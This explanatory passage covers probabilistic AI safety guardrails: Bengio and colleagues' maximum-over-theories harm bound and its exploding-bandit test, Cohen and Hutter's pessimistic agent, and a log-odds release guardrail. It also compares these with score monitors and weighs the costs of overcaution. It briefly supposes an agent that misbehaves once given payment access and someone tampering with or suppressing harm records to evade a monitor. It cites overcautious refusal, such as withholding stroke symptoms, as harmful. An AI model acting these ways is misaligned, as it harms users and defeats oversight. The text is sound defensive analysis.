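Unlucky data can lower the correct theory's posterior, but the proof uses the fact that the reciprocal of that posterior does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, which the betting test for labelled cases also uses, the probability that the posterior ever falls below α is therefore at most α/P(true theory). As long as the posterior is at least α, the method keeps the correct theory, because the running total can't exceed 1. The maximum then includes the correct harm probability, so it can't be lower than that probability.

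The data need not be independent, and their distribution may change over time if some theory describes how it changes. The correct theory must be on the list with a prior above zero, and the operator must be able to calculate the posteriors. Someone must also supply information about what counts as harm. The guarantee weakens quickly as the list grows. With a million equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires an α below one in 20 million.

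#### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has some of ten possible features, and its average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list. Each pull adds random noise to the reward. The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a set level, so an agent that seeks high rewards tends to choose dangerous levers. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all are equally probable at the start. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls.

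Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail rejected few levers when α was close to 1, and the machine often exploded. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions and little reward. For values in between, it performed sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse than a guardrail that uses the ordinary average over theories.

A separate test, with the guardrail switched off, compared the estimates with the true probabilities. At larger values of α, the estimate was high enough far more often than the guarantee requires, but the comparison included many levers that posed little danger. For levers with a true explosion probability of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. An operator who checked only the overall frequency would miss these underestimates for the actions that matter most.

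The guarantee does not rule out such errors. With 1,024 equally probable theories, the guaranteed probability is above zero only for α below about 0.001 and reaches 95% at about 0.00005. At those values the guardrail is extremely strict.

A separate problem is that the limit C applies to each action and does not limit the risk of a whole task. If every pull has a 10% chance of an explosion, which C = 0.1 allows, the machine has a 93% chance of exploding within 25 pulls.

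#### Time and theories

A maximum over time covers the variation a monitor has observed. If harmless traffic sometimes scores 0.31, the operator learns this without having to explain why. To cover uncertainty about what the observations mean, the operator can take a maximum over theories, which can include harm that nobody has seen.

A maximum over theories and the highest past score also respond differently to a long quiet period. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks without harm, and none of them involve payments. A theory that each task has a 1% chance of harm loses almost all its support, because it gave this record a probability of only 0.004%. But a theory that the agent misbehaves only once it has access to payments predicted the record as well as the theory that the agent is harmless, so its posterior has not fallen relative to that of the harmless theory. The maximum over theories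 can therefore still warn the operator before the first payment task, while the highest past score contains no information about such tasks.

A similar argument applies to faults in the monitor. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when the system records harm. While the recording works, the data can't distinguish between them. With a small enough α, the method keeps both, so a guardrail that counts tampering with the records as harm could block the first attempt. If somebody suppressed the high scores, a rolling maximum of recorded scores would just fall.

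However, a maximum over theories fails if the right theory isn't on the list, and nobody can yet calculate the posteriors exactly for a large AI system. A rolling maximum of recent scores takes a few lines of code and can reveal a sudden change that no listed theory predicts. An operator who has both should keep the score-based alarm running, because unusual scores may be the first sign of an error in the list of theories.

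### Agents and predictors that build in caution

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) builds the maximum over theories into the agent. The agent takes its most probable models of the world until they cover a chosen share of its belief, such as 95%. It then picks the plan whose worst result across these models is best. Such an agent would avoid anything new, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person, when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's worst case.

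Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer wants, never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The designer doesn't have to describe the event, but it must belong to a class that the agent's models can represent. The mentor may still cause it, and the agent may then repeat it. The agent they define requires too much computation to build.

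*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the bandit work, uses a different limit. It describes a system trained to give honest probabilities, with no reward for the effects of its answers. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail uses the same system to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by α or more. Here α is a tolerance for harm, not a cut-off for theories. The harm probability approximates an average over theories instead of a maximum, so the caution has to come from a low α.

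Suppose an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%. The log-odds rise by 0.69, so the guardrail withholds the answer if α is 0.5 and releases it if α is 1. A rise from 10% to about 18% is the same increase in log-odds, so the same α permits a much larger absolute increase when harm is already more likely.

The risk from individually acceptable answers can also add up. If ten answers each raise the log-odds by 0.3 and the effects accumulate, the total rise is 3, which takes a probability of 0.1% to about 2%. An α of 0.5 would allow all ten. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A_safe, on the rise in log-odds over the whole deployment. They note that staying below α each time does not ensure staying below A_safe, and suggest a risk budget that each release draws on. They leave its design to future work.

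Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a predictor that would break the second limit. The bound is the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those with about the same training error. The other is the factor by which training can increase this share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors that training never rewards. They acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice. The theorem also measures harm by the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign from the same data, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal. It doesn't cover misuse by people either.

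### The price of caution

A cautious estimate blocks harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2024, because some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still predict that harmless actions will cause harm. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which agents that always planned for the worst case did more harm than good.

Withholding an answer can also be unsafe. A medical assistant that refuses to describe the symptoms of a stroke may cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Bengio and colleagues assume that doing nothing is the safe choice in their 2026 guardrail, and they say that situations where it isn't need a separate analysis.

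Suppose stopping a harmless task costs $20 and letting a harmful one through costs $10,000. Stopping a task is then worthwhile when its probability of harm is above about 0.2%. If the operator's estimate of that probability is ten times too high, the operator will also stop tasks with a true probability of 0.02%. Stopping such a task costs $20 and prevents $2 of expected harm.

Safety margins compound when people add them separately. One team may use a maximum over theories that raises the risk estimate tenfold, and another may set the tolerance at a tenth of the appropriate level. Together they stop tasks at a hundredth of that level. The written alarm policy should therefore list every margin, so that whoever sets the tolerance knows how cautious the estimate already is.

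Too many false alarms can also make a cautious monitor less protective than a lenient one. Suppose the cautious monitor flags 90% of attacks but raises so many false alarms that reviewers examine only half of its alarms properly, so they stop 45% of attacks. The lenient monitor flags only 60%, but reviewers examine 95% of its alarms properly, so they stop 57%. These figures are invented, but an operator can measure the real ones by counting how many of the inserted test cases the reviewers stop.
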